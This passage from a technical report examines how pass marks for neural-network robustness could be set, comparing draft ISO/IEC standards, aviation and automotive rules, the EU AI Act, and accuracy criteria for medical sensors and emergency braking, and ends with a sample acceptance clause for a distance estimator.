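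Three of the draft's methods lead to a pass or a fail. One measures how much average performance drops under a disturbance and compares the drop with the threshold. The draft gives both random noise and adversarial search as examples of suitable disturbances, but the choice between them can change the result. For the fuel sensor with standard training, random noise raised the mean relative error by 2.15 percentage points and adversarial search raised it by 37.27, so a threshold of 5 points would pass the network under random noise and fail it under adversarial search. The drop also doesn't measure how accurate the network was beforehand, so an estimator that is wrong by 50% with or without noise shows no drop.

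The method closest to a verified rate applies a specified disturbance to each test input and passes the network if the percentage of failed inputs is below a threshold. In the earlier ten-input example, the estimator's error exceeds the tolerance on two inputs under random noise and on three under adversarial search, and four inputs lack a certificate. With a threshold of 25%, the estimator passes the random test and fails the adversarial one. With a threshold of 35%, it passes both tests but would fail if every input without a certificate counted as a failure.

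The draft has no rule for undecided inputs, because a test always gives a result. A developer using a verified rate here would have to count undecided inputs as failures to keep the guarantee. The draft also compares the measured percentage with the threshold without allowing for sample size. An estimator with no failures on ten inputs would meet any threshold above zero, although its true failure rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

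The remaining pass-or-fail method uses a critical probability. The developer estimates how likely a random perturbation is to break the property and compares the result with a limit fixed beforehand. Ordinary sampling is slow when failures are rare. If one draw in a million breaks the property, finding 100 failures takes about 100 million draws. Multi-level splitting, one of the techniques that the draft cites, reaches rare failures in stages. An engineer first estimates how often the error exceeds a low level, say 0.1 m, then samples near the draws that exceeded it to estimate how often the error exceeds a higher level, and continues up to the tolerance. If each of six stages has a probability of one in ten, the overall probability of failure is one in a million, and each stage needs only a few thousand draws.

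This probability is taken over the noise around a single input, whereas a verified rate is taken over a collection of inputs. If one in a million noise draws around an input is harmful, the input would pass a limit of one in 100,000, but a complete verifier would refute its robustness. According to the draft, these statistical methods are not sound, unlike formal verification, but they can explore more of the input space and find counterexamples.

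The draft covers two other kinds of measurement, one that estimates the smallest perturbation that changes a decision and one that measures how sharply the network's output curves. It recommends using these only to compare models, not as absolute assessments. Verified rates from an incomplete verifier, by contrast, are valid as absolute minimums but can mislead in comparisons, as they did for Airbus's two loads-to-stress networks.

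Some of the draft's other rules would strengthen a pass mark. The developer must evaluate robustness in each part of the domain against that part's threshold, and justify how the domain is divided. The developer could then no longer mask the large errors at the smallest fuel quantities by averaging over all quantities. The developer must also test meaningful combinations of disturbances and, once the network is in service, regularly collect new data and test the network against the original thresholds.

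### Aviation guidance

EASA's concept paper lists objectives for companies seeking approval for machine learning, along with ways to meet them. One objective is to verify that the trained model is stable across its whole operating domain. The company must consider disturbances such as sensor noise, and must cover ordinary conditions as well as edge and corner cases, in which one or more conditions are extreme. A separate objective is to verify that the model is robust in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog for a camera, and when given adversarial inputs or inputs from outside the training distribution. The company must repeat both checks on the version of the model that runs on the aircraft.

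A certificate for small sensor noise would count mainly towards stability in this scheme. Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues note in *MLEAP* that ISO/IEC uses "robustness" for both ordinary and adverse inputs, whereas EASA separates them. A requirement for "95% verified robustness" could therefore mean different things to an aviation engineer and someone using the ISO/IEC standards, unless it states the perturbation set.

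EASA considers formal methods promising for the robustness objective but notes that they currently seem limited to local evaluations, while the stability objective covers the whole operating domain. MLEAP, a two-year research project that EASA commissioned and that ended in 2024, looked for ways to close this gap. Belkacem and colleagues concluded that engineers can verify most stability and robustness properties only locally, except where a network has few inputs. They recommend sampling to cover the domain and formal proofs to examine selected regions. Numalis, one of the project's three partners, makes a formal verification tool and edits the 24029 series. It therefore has an interest in promoting formal methods, which makes the finding that they work mostly locally more credible.

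The project set goals for two of its test cases: a word error rate of 10% for transcribing air traffic control instructions, and 95% accuracy for detecting damage on aircraft. These were research targets, not approval limits. Belkacem and colleagues also question what 95% accuracy means if we don't know how the 5% of errors are distributed. Errors scattered across all conditions are a different problem from an estimator that always fails in low sun.

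EASA's concept paper does ask for one kind of number. Applicants should provide a bound on the generalisation gap G, the difference between the error in development and the error in operation:

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. (This δ is unrelated to the output change in a stability proof.) The agency specifies neither value. It gives an example of a bound for a training set of n examples and a family of models with complexity d, known as the VC dimension:

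G < √[(d × log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n]

With a million training examples, d = 100,000 and δ = 5%, the bound is about 0.55, so the error rate in operation could be up to 55 percentage points higher than in training. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks. A large separate test set gives a bound that doesn't depend on the model's complexity. With 10,000 randomly drawn test inputs, the error rates in testing and operation differ by at most 1.4 percentage points, with 95% confidence, by a standard calculation. The same calculation works for a verified rate, provided that the inputs are a random sample of the conditions in service. An applicant could then extend a set of local proofs to the operating domain, but only as a probabilistic claim.

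### Aviation rules in preparation

EASA is turning this guidance into rules. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026) and contains general specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply these specifications to the individual areas of aviation. The proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, dated 3 June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate without a human present (EASA, 2026). EASA took comments on it until 12 August.

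EASA's comments suggest that the rules won't contain a universal pass mark. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency explains that organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators and detect deviations from them. It also plans to initially limit how critical an AI system may be. Aviation grades software and hardware by the consequences of failure, from level A for the most serious to level E for the least. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, EASA's existing guidance initially excludes machine learning from items at levels A and B, so no verified rate would currently be enough for approval of functions at those levels.

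The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual projects. Collins Aerospace, the company behind the remaining-life networks, proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the company chose a level D function to keep the risk low. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on what evidence would show compliance and recorded this in an "issue paper", a document that settles certification questions for a particular project.

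Both regulators also expect to use industry standards. A joint committee of the aviation standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE is working on ARP6983/ED-324, a standard for developing and approving aircraft systems that contain machine learning. The standard was still unfinished when Bezzecchi and colleagues compared the two regulators in 2025. Because it covers the development process, it is unlikely to set a single robustness figure for every product.

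Under an EASA principle, an organisation that relies on an AI-based tool's output in a safety-related activity, without an independent check of that output, should have the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk. Tools may not need qualification if somebody fully checks their output. Applied to verifiers, this principle favours proofs that a small, separate program can check, because the regulator could then qualify the checker instead of the whole verifier.

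### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, deals with malfunctions. Its numerical targets, including fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour at the strictest level, cover events such as a failing transistor. They don't cover a distance-estimating network that misjudges a dirty lorry in low sun while every part of the car is working as designed.

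ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise because a function is inadequate for the situation, even though nothing has broken. The developer must specify an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk and then a validation target, which is the amount of evidence needed to show that the system meets the criterion. For example, a developer might accept one hazardous braking error per million hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about three million hours of driving without such an error. The standard describes principles for choosing the criterion, such as that the system should be at least as safe as existing vehicles, but the developer chooses the number.

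A verified rate does not directly show whether a component meets this kind of criterion. If a verifier certifies 95% of recorded inputs, the remaining 5% might fail under some permitted noise. The rate of hazardous errors also depends on how often that noise occurs, how long the wrong estimate lasts and whether the controller reacts to it. A developer would need a separate argument for each of these factors.

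ISO/PAS 8800 applies the approach of both standards to AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full standard. The developer derives requirements for the AI component from the vehicle's safety requirements, then assembles evidence into an argument that the component meets them. Robustness is among the properties to consider. The requirements for the distance estimator could include a minimum verified rate, if the developer can show that the figure follows from the risk to people on the road.

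### Functional safety and the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing functional safety standards. Class II cannot fully meet them, but engineers can identify additional properties and methods that would compensate. For class III, engineers cannot identify such properties and methods. A small estimator that a verifier can analyse is a plausible candidate for class II, with formal proofs among the additional methods. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it does not impose requirements. ISO and IEC started a successor, TS 22440, to turn its guidance into requirements.

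Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and providers must take measures against adversarial inputs where appropriate. Providers must also declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 15 sets no minimum values, though it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

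Article 9 of the Act comes closer to setting a pass mark. It requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. As in the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, the provider chooses the threshold but must do so before the test. Levy and Perl cite legal research by Ebers, who found that providers largely certify their own compliance with the Act. In such cases, the same company may choose the threshold, run the test and declare the result.

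These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Article 15 also doesn't apply directly to cars or aircraft, but the EU has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes rules under the laws for those products. NPA 2025-07 is part of this process, and EASA describes it as a response to the chapter of the Act that contains Article 15.

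European standards could still set numerical minimums. JTC 21, a committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, drafts standards that support the Act, including one on accuracy and robustness. If the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. A minimum verified rate in such a standard would therefore have considerable legal weight without appearing in the Act. JTC 21 also collaborated on ISO/IEC 24029-2, which contains a method for proving robustness but no minimum level.

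### Who should set the threshold?

Levy and Perl want a public authority to set the highest acceptable failure probability and the domain to which it applies. A statistical tool then calculates an upper bound on the product's failure probability without access to the network's internals, and the product passes if the bound does not exceed the authority's limit. This separates the judgement about acceptable risk from the measurement. It also gives the certificate a clear meaning, because anyone can check the result by repeating the test against the same limit.

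The main precedent for pass marks is aviation, where a critical function such as flight control must have a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. That limit applies to a function of the aircraft. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires more rigorous development as the consequences of failure become more serious, but it does not assign a failure probability to a program. The precedent therefore supports a fixed limit on harm better than it supports a fixed score for one component.

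The scheme's measurement also has weaknesses. Its tool, RoMA, applies random perturbations to an input and records the classifier's highest confidence in a wrong label each time. If these values are normally distributed, or become so after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the distribution to calculate how often a wrong label would exceed a set confidence. An extended version, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs from one class and adds a margin for sampling error.

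On networks small enough for an exact calculation, including those for ACAS Xu, RoMA's results differed from the true probabilities by less than 1%, and RoMA took under 16 minutes while the exact calculation took hours. If that 1% means one percentage point, the comparison supports using RoMA for a limit of 5%, but gives little support for a limit of one in a million, where the result depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the assumption does not always hold. gRoMA includes only inputs that the network classifies correctly without noise, the same denominator that gave the less accurate network the better result in the airplane example.

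These problems are with the tool, and an authority could set a limit for a different measurement. A common limit would let buyers and regulators compare products, and developers would know from the start what they have to achieve. It would also give suppliers less room to choose lenient limits. Under the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, one supplier could allow 5% of inputs to fail and another 30%, and both could call their networks robust if they documented their reasons.

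One argument against a common pass mark is that hazards differ. Errors at small fuel quantities usually matter little to an injection system, so a limit that suits a braking system could force the injection system's developer to give up ordinary accuracy for unnecessary protection. Another is that the rest of the system may catch errors. If an independent radar catches 99 of every 100 dangerous errors that a distance estimator makes, the estimator could make such errors 100 times as often as one without a backup and the car would be equally safe. EASA's position is that the amount of assurance should be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system.

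Sensors differ too, so the same percentage can mean very different achievements. A rate of 90% under 1% noise on eight readings is not equivalent to 90% under a brightness change of 2/255 in every pixel of an image. The rate also depends on the verifier, as the airplane keypoint network showed. A single pass mark for all products would therefore favour networks that are easy to analyse, and it would become outdated as verifiers improve.

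A developer and a regulator can agree on a threshold for each project, instead of applying one number to everyone or letting each developer choose alone. In the FAA's process, Collins proposed the evidence for its altitude network, but the regulator had to agree to it. Such an agreement can account for the particular hazard and still prevent a developer from choosing a convenient threshold. But thresholds agreed project by project are hard for other companies to predict and for buyers to compare.

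A standard could reduce that disadvantage by specifying how to measure a verified rate, including the denominator and the verifier's time limit, without setting a minimum rate, which could still depend on the hazard. If two suppliers of similar distance estimators then proposed thresholds of 95% and 70%, the regulator could compare them and ask the second supplier to justify the lower threshold.

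## How do medical and vehicle rules use the proportion of results that pass?

Medical regulators have long accepted sensors based on the proportion of readings that fall within a tolerance, and in several cases they write the required proportion into the rule. Engineers measure this proportion by comparing a device's readings with those of a better instrument, which guarantees nothing about untested readings. The equivalent figure for a learned estimator is its ordinary test accuracy, which can be much higher than its verified rate. A 90% pass mark in a medical rule therefore doesn't justify requiring a 90% verified rate, but rules with the same structure may still suit learned estimators.

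### Glucose meters

Many people with diabetes use a meter that measures the glucose in a drop of blood from a fingertip. The 2013 edition of ISO 15197, the international standard for these meters, compares their results with the true value, which comes from a laboratory instrument. At least 95% of results must be within 15 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre) of the true value when that value is below 100 mg/dL, and within 15% of it otherwise. The fixed tolerance at low values avoids the fuel sensor's problem, where relative errors grew very large for small quantities. The two tolerances are equal at 100 mg/dL, so the limit does not drop suddenly there, as it does in Airbus's limits for stress estimates.

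Under a second criterion, at least 99% of results must fall in the two safest zones of an error grid, a chart of readings against true values. The zones show how much harm a patient could suffer by acting on a reading.

A meter must meet the 95% criterion with each of three batches of test strips, so a batch with 200 results needs at least 190 passes. ISO compares the observed percentage directly with the limit, although 190 passes out of 200 give 95% confidence only that the true proportion is above about 92%.

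### Continuous glucose monitors

A continuous glucose monitor estimates glucose every few minutes using a sensor under the skin. Some monitors send their readings to a system that doses insulin automatically, so a bad reading can cause harm before anyone sees it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set numerical requirements for these monitors in *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022). This regulation applies the same figures to every manufacturer, whereas the AI standards mostly leave the figure to the developer.

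The FDA sets seven minimum proportions for adults. For each one, the manufacturer calculates a lower confidence bound, which the true proportion exceeds with 95% confidence, and this bound must be above the minimum. The table applies the minimums to an invented study with 3,000 readings. The bounds assume that the readings are independent.

| Monitor's reading (mg/dL) | Tolerance | Readings within tolerance | Lower bound | FDA's limit | Result |
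|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | ±15 mg/dL | 356 of 400 (89.0%) | 86.1% | 85% | pass |
| 70 to 180 | ±15% | 1,248 of 1,600 (78.0%) | 76.2% | 70% | pass |
| Above 180 | ±15% | 850 of 1,000 (85.0%) | 83.0% | 80% | pass |
| Below 70 | ±40 mg/dL | 396 of 400 (99.0%) | 97.7% | 98% | fail |
| 70 to 180 | ±40% | 1,595 of 1,600 (99.7%) | 99.3% | 99% | pass |
| Above 180 | ±40% | 999 of 1,000 (99.9%) | 99.5% | 99% | pass |
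| All readings | ±20% | 2,700 of 3,000 (90.0%) | 89.1% | 87% | pass |

The monitor fails because four of its 400 low readings have large errors. The observed 99% is above the limit of 98%, but 400 readings are too few to show with 95% confidence that the true proportion is above 98%. With three large errors, the lower confidence bound would have been 98.1% and the monitor would have passed. It would also have passed with 4,000 low readings and the same 99%, because the bound would have been 98.7%. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to collect more data in the ranges where readings are scarce.

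The assumption of independence is doubtful for a continuous monitor. Two readings taken five minutes apart from the same person share much of their error, so 400 readings from ten people contain less information than 400 readings from 400 people. The regulation fixes the confidence level but not the method for calculating the bound. Independence is also doubtful for successive frames from a car's camera.

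The tolerances come in pairs because some errors are more serious than others. Up to 30% of readings in the middle range may be off by more than 15%, but fewer than 1% may be off by more than 40%. The FDA also bans two misreadings that the 40% tolerance alone would allow in a few cases. The monitor must never read below 70 when the true value is above 180, or above 180 when the true value is below 70. The second error is especially dangerous because a dosing system could give more insulin to someone whose glucose is already too low.

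The strength of a ban depends on the test used to enforce it. If none of the 1,000 high readings in the invented study is a banned misreading, up to about 0.3% of such readings could still be banned misreadings in use, at 95% confidence. For a learned estimator, an engineer could use a verifier to check a wide tolerance that must hold for every recorded input and a narrow one that must hold for a stated proportion of them. The wide tolerance is easier to prove, as results for the airplane keypoint network showed.

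The FDA also limits errors in the direction of change. When the true value is falling by more than 2 mg/dL per minute, no more than 1% of readings may show a rise of more than 1 mg/dL per minute, and a similar limit applies to rapid rises. These limits have no confidence bound, and the wording doesn't make clear whether the 1% is a share of all readings or only of those taken during a rapid change. If glucose is falling that fast during 100 of 10,000 readings and the monitor shows such a rise in 20 of them, the errors are 0.2% of all readings but 20% of those taken during a rapid fall.

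Unlike ISO 15197, the FDA sorts readings by the value the monitor displays. This suits a user or a dosing system, which has only that value to act on, but it can hide missed cases of low glucose. If a monitor shows 100 when the true value is 60, the error counts in the middle range, where many accurate readings may outweigh it. To compensate, the label must also give accuracy in five ranges of true glucose and the rates of missed and false alerts.

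Other requirements set no numerical pass mark. Performance must be consistent for as long as the patient wears the sensor, and it must be "clinically acceptable" when substances such as medications could interfere. The manufacturer also needs data showing similar accuracy in children, or a justification for leaving them out.

The FDA created this device class in response to Dexcom's December 2017 request for its G6 monitor. The limits may therefore partly reflect what a good monitor could achieve at the time. A regulator setting a minimum verified rate would face the same choice between what safety requires and what current products achieve.

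### Blood-pressure monitors

ISO 81060-2, the standard for clinical tests of automatic blood-pressure monitors, sets a proportion indirectly. The current version is the 2018 edition with amendments from 2020 and 2024, according to BSI's *Non-invasive sphygmomanometers* (2024). A study in the general population needs at least 85 people and 255 pairs of readings, usually three per person. The error for each pair is the difference between the monitor's reading and the reference, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg).

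Across all 255 pairs, the mean error must be within 5 mmHg of zero and the standard deviation must be at most 8 mmHg. These limits alone are fairly lenient, because if the errors follow a normal distribution, a monitor exactly at both limits has an error of 10 mmHg or less in only about 70% of readings.

A second criterion averages the errors for each person and looks at how these averages vary from one person to another. An error of up to 10 mmHg is tolerable, and the estimated probability of a tolerable error must be at least 85%. For a mean error m and a standard deviation s, the condition is:

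Φ((10 − m)/s) − Φ((−10 − m)/s) ≥ 0.85

Here Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. A monitor with a consistent bias has to be more precise to pass. The standard deviation of the errors may be up to 6.95 mmHg when the mean error is zero, 6.65 when it is 2 mmHg, 5.64 when it is 4 and about 4.8 when it is 5.

Using the mean and standard deviation gets more information from a small study than counting passes and fails, because it takes the size of each error into account. But the calculation assumes that the errors are normally distributed. Suppose a monitor is exactly right for 81 of the 85 people and reads 30 mmHg too high for the other four. The mean error is 1.4 mmHg and the standard deviation is 6.4 mmHg, so the monitor passes both criteria. In a normal distribution with those values, only about four errors in a million would be 30 mmHg or more, but nearly 5% of the people had an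 error that large.

The pass is still correct under the standard, since 95% of the people had a tolerable error, but the summary doesn't show how large the remaining errors are. Learned estimators are likely to have this pattern of errors, small on familiar inputs and very large on a few others. An assessor who has a verifier's result for each input doesn't need to assume how the errors are distributed.

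An average can also hide an error that varies with the quantity being measured. A monitor that reads 6 mmHg too high at high pressures and 6 mmHg too low at low ones may have a mean error of zero. A calculator on Wolfram Cloud accounts for this with an input for the slope of the errors against blood pressure. Users also enter how confident they need to be that the proportion of tolerable errors is high enough.

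The standard sets quotas for the test cases. At least 30% of the participants must be men and at least 30% women. At least 5% of the systolic readings (the higher of the two blood-pressure values) must be 100 mmHg or lower, at least 20% must be 140 or higher, and at least 5% must be 160 or higher. A manufacturer therefore can't pass by testing mostly healthy young people. An estimator's acceptance test could have similar quotas, for example for night images or short distances.

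### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger or earlobe to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that carries oxygen. Its main accuracy criterion has been a single figure for all test readings, the root-mean-square error:

Arms = √[Σ(reading − true saturation)² / n]

The FDA's 2013 guidance limits a pulse oximeter's root-mean-square error, measured against blood samples, to 3.0 percentage points for most finger sensors and 3.5 for ear clips and sensors that use reflected light. Manufacturers measure this error in the laboratory by lowering the oxygen in the air that healthy volunteers breathe. The guidance recommended at least 200 pairs of oximeter and blood readings from at least ten people. It also recommended that at least two of those people, or 15% of the group if that is more, have dark skin.

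If the errors are normal and average zero, an Arms of 3.0 means about 68% of readings are within 3 points of the true value and 95% are within 6. A patient with a true saturation of 88%, which is low enough to need attention, could therefore get a reassuring reading of 94% from a device that meets the limit. Arms also weights overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, although an overestimate is usually more dangerous because it hides a lack of oxygen.

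Pooling the readings from different people creates another problem. Suppose 85% of them come from people with lighter skin and have an Arms of 2 points, while the remaining 15% come from people with darker skin and have an Arms of 5. The combined figure is:

√(0.85 × 2² + 0.15 × 5²) = 2.67

The device passes, and the smaller group's error could rise to 6.1 points before the combined figure reached the limit of 3.0. Requiring some participants with dark skin did not prevent the device from passing, because no separate limit applied to their error. Even with a separate limit, two people would be too few to estimate that group's error reliably.

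Hospital records showed that the difference was real. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken within ten minutes. When the oximeter read 92 to 96%, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. The study used recorded race as a stand-in for skin colour. Saturation can change in ten minutes, but the delay alone would not easily explain why oximeters missed low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients. The patients were also sicker than the volunteers in laboratory tests, which may explain some of the errors in both groups.

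Researchers first reported nearly 40 years ago that pulse oximeters perform worse in people with darker skin, according to a commentary by Michael Lipnick and colleagues summarised in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. Throughout that time, a device could satisfy the acceptance criterion without anyone properly measuring the difference.

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. It recommends larger studies and both subjective and objective assessments of skin tone, including the ten-shade Monk scale (RAPS, *Pulse oximeters*). Data from ordinary care would supplement the laboratory tests. A manufacturer that already has evidence of comparable performance across skin tones could update its label after a review of about 30 days (Healthcare IT News, *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*).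 Lipnick and colleagues welcomed the draft but warned that it could have unintended consequences without further refinement.

The guidance was still a draft in June 2026, when Chen (2026) examined 726 FDA-cleared oximeters in *Pulse Oximeter 510(k) Map*. All of them reached the market by showing substantial equivalence to an earlier device. A weakness in an acceptance criterion can therefore still affect new products after the criterion is dropped, because they are compared with older products that met it.

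Darkness could affect a camera-based estimator much as skin tone affected oximeters. If night images make up a tenth of the test set, a verified rate of 95% might combine 99% by day with 59% at night. Separate pass marks for day and night would reveal the difference. Oximeter manufacturers knew that skin tone could matter, but separate pass marks help only with conditions that somebody thought to record.

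### Automatic emergency braking

Whole-vehicle tests are closer to the distance estimator's job. An automatic emergency braking system detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. The United Nations and the United States test these systems in similar ways but treat a failed run very differently.

UN Regulation 152, which covers passenger cars and light vans, originally had no rule for failed test runs. Carmakers supported a statistical approach, and the responsible working party postponed its decision, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A later supplement covers the number of runs and the assessment of failures, and GlobalAutoRegs's *UN R152* (2020) lists it as adopted.

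The test laboratory now performs each scenario twice. A scenario is one test set-up at one speed and one vehicle load. The vehicle must succeed in two runs to pass a scenario, and if one of the first two fails, the laboratory may repeat it once. At most 10% of all runs may fail in the car category and in the pedestrian category, and at most 20% in the bicycle category. If the car category has 20 scenarios and one run fails in each of four, the laboratory performs 44 runs, of which 9.1% fail, and the vehicle passes. If one run also fails in a fifth scenario, 5 of 45 runs fail, or 11.1%, and the vehicle fails.

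The manufacturer and the laboratory also have to look for the root cause of every failed run. The regulation is meant to prevent impacts or make them less severe, so a run at higher speed can pass despite a collision if the impact is slow enough.

The US standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, requires that the vehicle not touch the car ahead or the pedestrian dummy in any test run, at speeds up to 100 km/h. Carmakers asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to accept five successes in seven runs, or three in five, but the agency refused in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

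The difference is large even for a fairly reliable vehicle. Suppose there are 20 scenarios and the vehicle has an independent 2% chance of failing each run. It would have about a 98% chance of passing under the UN's procedure, but a 45% chance if it had to succeed in all 40 runs. The US standard also sets no maximum number of runs, so a vehicle with any real chance of failure would eventually fail if NHTSA kept testing.

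NHTSA mainly argues that repeated runs exist to correct for human test drivers. The US standard for ordinary brakes allows several attempts because a driver may need three or four stops to achieve the brakes' best performance. But in the emergency braking tests, the system brakes or a robot presses the pedal. NHTSA also points out that repetition can't correct for conditions that are the same in every run, such as a particular track's surface.

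The second point is sound, and it also applies to learned estimators. Running the same network repeatedly on the same recorded image normally gives the same answer, so extra repetitions add no evidence. The argument about drivers is less convincing, because removing the driver did not remove the variation. In a test with a braking car ahead, one vehicle in NHTSA's research avoided contact in only two of five runs. NHTSA expects manufacturers to deal with such variation by building in a larger margin.

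Carmakers also asked NHTSA to permit impacts at up to 10 km/h. The agency estimated that, in pedestrian crashes alone, this would cause an additional 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, three serious injuries and one death each year. The limit can therefore be justified by the injuries and deaths it would prevent, which is not true of any of the benchmark scores for classifiers.

Carmakers warned that the strict no-contact requirement would increase false braking. A system that brakes at the slightest sign of an obstacle will rarely hit anything, but it may brake for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. NHTSA called the warning speculative because the carmakers had provided no data on how often this would happen, but the agency had no such data either. FMVSS 127 includes two tests for false braking, which NHTSA acknowledges are not comprehensive, and the agency can order recalls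 for problems the tests miss. The UN regulation's introduction, which the Automotive Industry Standards Committee (2026) repeats in India's version, warns against false braking that encourages drivers to switch the system off.

NHTSA based its case for the requirement partly on rapid progress. In an insurance institute's tests, the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car at 70 km/h in every run rose from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 model years. But on 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. In early tests, 2025 models had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite that title, the extension is only a proposal, so the 2029 deadline still applies. The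 announced changes don't relax the no-contact requirement, although NHTSA is asking for comments on whether the rule is practicable.

The industry's court challenge was on hold in April 2026 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). Safety campaigners oppose the delay, which a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) calls unnecessary. Setting a strict pass mark before most products can meet it lets the regulator hold developers to a high standard, but as this episode illustrates, the regulator may have to postpone the requirement if progress is slower than expected.

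### Adapting these rules to a verified rate

The no-contact rule in FMVSS 127 resembles the property that a verifier proves for one input. NHTSA can choose any distance between 12 and 40 m to the braking car ahead, and the vehicle has to avoid contact at all of them. A test run at one distance can show that a vehicle breaks this rule, but it can't prove that the vehicle complies at every distance. A certificate for a learned estimator covers the whole perturbation set, so a standard can require the property to hold for every perturbation of an input and still set the pass mark as a percentage of inputs.

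The UN's repeat run can let a marginal vehicle pass the track test by luck. Rerunning a sound verifier with more time does not carry this risk, because it can only settle inputs that were left undecided. An assessor could therefore allow reruns freely, provided that the perturbation set stays the same.

Dividing results into ranges by their estimated values can put the same input in two ranges. For example, if a criterion is stricter for estimated distances below 20 m, permitted noise could move an estimate from 19.8 to 20.3 m, out of the stricter range. Sorting by the true distance, as ISO 15197 does with glucose, avoids this because sensor noise doesn't change the true distance.

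The reference instrument must also be accurate enough. The FDA requires a precise laboratory method traceable to a recognised reference. If the instrument that records the true distance may be off by 0.1 m, a verifier that uses its readings must prove a tolerance of 0.4 m to guarantee the required 0.5 m.

Learned perception components can't easily match the coverage that medical tests achieve with a few hundred or a few thousand readings. Glucose, blood pressure and oxygen saturation are single quantities, and a study can include the whole range of each. Even so, the oximeter tests failed to control for one additional factor. A camera-based estimator depends on many more, such as light, rain, dirt on the lens and the shape of the vehicle ahead. Ten factors at three levels each produce 59,049 combinations, and testing each with 400 images would take more than 23 million images. Verification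 doesn't reduce that number, because a proof about sensor noise around a daytime image doesn't cover the same scene at night. Separate pass marks are therefore realistic only for the few factors that engineers expect to matter most.

Vehicle tests keep the number of conditions small by fixing most of them. NHTSA, for example, doesn't test in rain or fog, and it specifies the dummy and the headlamp alignment. This makes results repeatable and fair to manufacturers, but it leaves out many conditions in which a learned estimator is most likely to fail. The eight ranging sensors are easier to test than a camera, since a laboratory can place a target at known distances and reproduce the readings.

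## How would a pass mark be written and tested?

The distance estimator with eight ranging sensors is simple enough to use as an example for drafting an acceptance criterion. The clause below has a row for everything the developer and the assessor must agree on before the test. The numbers are invented.

| Element | Clause for the distance estimator |
|---|---|
| Operating domain | Vehicle ahead 5 to 30 m away, closing speed up to 10 m/s, −20 to 40 °C, dry road, rain or heavy spray, all eight sensors working |
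| Perturbation set | Each reading may change by up to 1%, and the changes in any two readings may differ by at most 0.6 percentage points |
| Tolerance | 0.5 m from the true distance |
| Required verified rate | 95% in each of the three road conditions |
| Confidence level | 95%, using the exact binomial bound |
| Sampling plan | 1,000 random inputs per condition, each from a different journey, which the assessor draws after the developer has frozen the network |
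| Undecided inputs | Count as failures |
| Verifier and time limit | A named version of a sound verifier that allows for rounding, with 60 seconds per input |
| Retesting | New inputs after any change to the network, processor, sensors, controller or operating domain |

The property is correctness, so the clause doesn't need a separate limit on ordinary accuracy. The clause has to specify the verifier and its time limit because they can change the rate as much as the network does. With a limit of 60 seconds per input, verifying 3,000 inputs takes at most 50 hours.

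The result applies only inside the operating domain, so the car also needs to detect when it has left that domain. Levy and Perl suggest a monitor that triggers a safe fallback manoeuvre when conditions go beyond those in the certificate.

### Which sensor errors belong in the perturbation set?

Engineers can measure the errors in the laboratory by testing new and aged sensors across the temperature range. Suppose they find that each sensor's readings scatter randomly, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05% of the distance, and that all eight sensors also drift together with temperature, by up to 0.35% in either direction.

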